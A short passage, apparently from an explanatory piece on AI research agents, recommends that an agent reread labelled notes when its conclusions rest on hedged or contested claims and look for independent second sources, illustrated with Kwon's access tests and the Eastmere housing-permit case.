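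Rereading therefore works best with labelled notes, because the agent can use the labels to decide when to reread. A developer could require rereading whenever a conclusion depends on a claim marked as hedged, contested or from an interested party. The agent should also look for a second source for those claims, since an independent check worked far better than warnings in Kwon's access tests. In the Eastmere case, only this extra search could find the university study, and it would need neutral terms such as "housing permits in towns near Eastmere" to have a good chance.
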